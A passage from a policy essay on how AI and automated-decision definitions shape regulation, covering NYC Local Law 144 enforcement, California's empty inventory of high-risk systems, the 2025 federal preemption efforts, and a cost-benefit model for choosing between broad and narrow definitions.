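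Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a hiring program passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 50 = 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but American discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an employer that publishes 0.6 gives potential plaintiffs evidence. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

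The published results are consistent with employers reasoning this way. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study auditors told researchers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail that test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the companies has seen the missing audits.

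A December 2025 audit by the New York State comptroller found New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years. Staff correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline.

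Both teams applied the same law, so the definition can't explain why one found a single problem and the other found 17. Closer checking evidently uncovers more problems. But city officials had the most trouble spotting breaches when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Applicants also struggle to spot breaches in those cases.

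A small change to the city's law would help with this by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement. Employers that believe their software is not covered would also have to file, and explain why. An employer that filed nothing would then be claiming to use no scoring software, and an inspector could check that claim against its contracts. AI Now's public list of exclusions would have done much the same for city agencies.

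### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law required the Department of Technology to compile an inventory of state agencies' "high-risk automated decision systems". The fairly broad definition covered programs based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation, if agencies use them to assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It excluded calculators, databases and spam filters.

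The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had responded and none had declared a high-risk system. Yet the state's prison department used COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending. The state's employment department had used commercial software to score unemployment claims for fraud. At the end of 2020 it suspended payments on 1.1 million claims, and the state's Legislative Analyst's Office later found that about 600,000 of them were legitimate.

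The agencies may have reasoned that a score does not make the decision if staff only consult it. That argument is weak because the definition includes programs that assist a decision. Wider wording probably would not have produced a better answer. Somebody needed to compare the agencies' returns with their contracts and what journalists had already published.

Officials may also have been thinking of a different kind of machine. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (P. M. Krafft and colleagues, 2020) found that the AI researchers it surveyed preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while the policy documents it reviewed more often compared machines with human thought or behaviour. Weitzel later found such comparisons in about half of the legal and policy documents that define AI. Krafft and colleagues argue that technical definitions cover more of the systems already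 in use, whereas human comparisons suit hypothetical future systems and can draw attention away from present harms. An official who thinks of AI as a machine with a mind could easily overlook a reoffending score, though nobody has shown that this happened in California.

### When a broad definition removes protection

A broad definition reduces regulation when it is used in a law that stops others from regulating, even though people who want more regulation usually favour broad definitions. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Cavello and colleagues trace the term "automated decision systems" to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, whose sponsors had wanted to regulate more programs.

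The bill's definition of an automated decision system began with "any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process had to produce a simplified output, such as a score, that materially influenced or replaced human decisions. California's inventory law and New York's Local Law 144 use almost the same words. New York chose its wording to protect job applicants, but similar wording in the bill would have helped make Local Law 144 unenforceable. Colorado's AI law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions would also have been at risk.

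Among the benefits programs, a state could not have enforced a special audit rule for a regression it bought from a national supplier, because a regression is a product of statistical modelling. Oddly, it could have regulated a clerk's spreadsheet as strictly as it liked, because the spreadsheet's €500 rule derives from none of the listed techniques.

The bill exempted general laws that treat AI and comparable systems alike. A ban on hiring discrimination and a duty to give reasons for any refusal of benefits would both have survived. States that had written technology-neutral rules would have lost much less than those that had defined automated decisions. This is a practical reason to leave AI undefined, at least where a state expects Congress to intervene.

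Supporters of the moratorium made it broad so that states could not impose the same duties on the same product by calling it an automated decision system instead of "AI". Otherwise, companies would still have faced different rules in every state. But the bill contained no federal rules for hiring or credit scores to replace the state ones, which made uniformity less valuable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025.

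In December 2025 President Trump pursued a similar aim through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order does not define AI or a "State AI law", so officials have wide discretion over which laws to list. It also called for officials to propose that Congress override conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety or a state government's own use of AI. Under such a federal law, a state could lose its AI rules for employers but keep those for its own benefits offices.

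A drafter can avoid part of this problem by using two definitions in one statute. A broad definition could determine which systems the federal duties cover, and a narrower one could determine which state laws the statute preempts. Using one definition for both is simpler, but then whenever Congress extends the federal duties to another system, people also lose the protection state law gave them against it.

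### Choosing which way to be wrong

Weitzel advises lawmakers to choose the error that does less damage in the field they are regulating. He would accept an overly broad definition for autonomous weapons, because the worst outcome there is a developer designing a weapon to fall just outside the rules. For telemarketing, he would accept an overly narrow one, because a few more unwanted calls do less damage than making every mobile app developer spend thousands of dollars on compliance.

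He applies the same reasoning to how vague a definition should be. Vague definitions suit new fields, where regulators need room to adapt, but they deter cautious companies and attract those that hope to exploit the uncertainty. More detailed ones work in settled fields but can fail badly elsewhere. For example, a law on abusive images that defined AI by the usual image-generation method of 2018 would have missed most generators by 2024, because they used a different method.

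O'Shaughnessy recommends that regulators start by default with a broad scope and narrow it only if they could not otherwise enforce the rule, or if the harm comes only from complex systems. He worries that people overlook the harm simple algorithms do because the mathematics looks objective. Robodebt and Idaho support this concern, but New York and California show that a broad scope achieves little if nobody checks claims to be outside it. The moratorium is an exception, because a broad scope there would have removed protection.

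Weitzel's advice is sensible but leaves open how much extra coverage is justified. To see what a lawmaker would need to know, suppose a country has 10,000 systems that affect people, and 200 of them will cause serious harm if nobody intervenes.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | 8,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmful systems covered | 190 | 120 | 70 |
| Harmless systems covered | 7,810 | 880 | 6,930 |
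| Harmful systems missed | 10 | 80 | −70 |

Let c be the cost of compliance for one system and h the value of preventing the harm from one system, and assume that compliance always prevents the harm. The broad rule is better if:

190h − 8,000c > 120h − 1,000c

70h > 7,000c

h > 100c

If compliance costs €5,000 per system, the broad rule is worth its extra cost only when preventing one harm is worth more than €500,000. Stopping a benefits program from wrongly cutting off thousands of people would be worth more than that, but preventing one wrongly rejected phone contract would not.

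The broad rule covers about 42 systems for each harm it prevents, but this average is misleading. The narrow rule prevents 120 harms and covers about eight systems for each. The broad rule prevents 70 more, but covers 100 additional systems for each of those. If preventing a harm is worth 60 times the cost of one system's compliance, the broad rule is better than no rule but worse than the narrow one.

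Compliance rarely prevents every harm. If it prevents a quarter of them, the break-even value rises from 100 to 400 times the cost of compliance. A broad rule can be worthwhile if its duties are cheap, even if they prevent fewer harms. An audit that costs €5,000 and prevents half the harms breaks even at €1 million per harm, while an entry in a public register that costs €200 and prevents a tenth of them breaks even at €200,000. A lawmaker could therefore require many systems to register and only a few to undergo audits, much as Richardson proposed for government decisions.

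New York's experience suggests that the break-even value should also be corrected for owners who ignore the rule. Owners of harmful systems may be the most likely to decide that the rule doesn't apply to them. If they comply half as often as other owners, the break-even value roughly doubles, to 199 times the cost of compliance. If all owners were equally likely to ignore the rule, costs and benefits would shrink in proportion and the break-even value would stay the same.

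The example also counts all harms equally, although one very bad system can do more harm than all the others combined. At A$5,000 each, the 7,000 extra systems under the broad rule would cost A$35 million. The second Robodebt settlement alone is worth up to A$548.5 million, more than 15 times as much. A narrow rule limited to machine learning would have missed Robodebt, but that favours the broad rule only if compliance would have stopped the scheme. Officials had already disregarded legal warnings and tribunal rulings, so they might have disregarded an audit too.

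Compliance costs are the easiest of these inputs to find out, because companies can ask auditors for a price. The others are mostly guesses. No government has a reliable count of the systems in use. New York's count depends on what agencies choose to report, and California's was zero. Nobody knows what share of systems cause serious harm, because incident databases mainly record failures that reach the press. No one appears to have applied a broad and a narrow definition to the same random sample of working systems to see how many harmful ones each would miss. The effect of compliance is unknown even for Local Law 144, because too few audits have been published for researchers to tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring.
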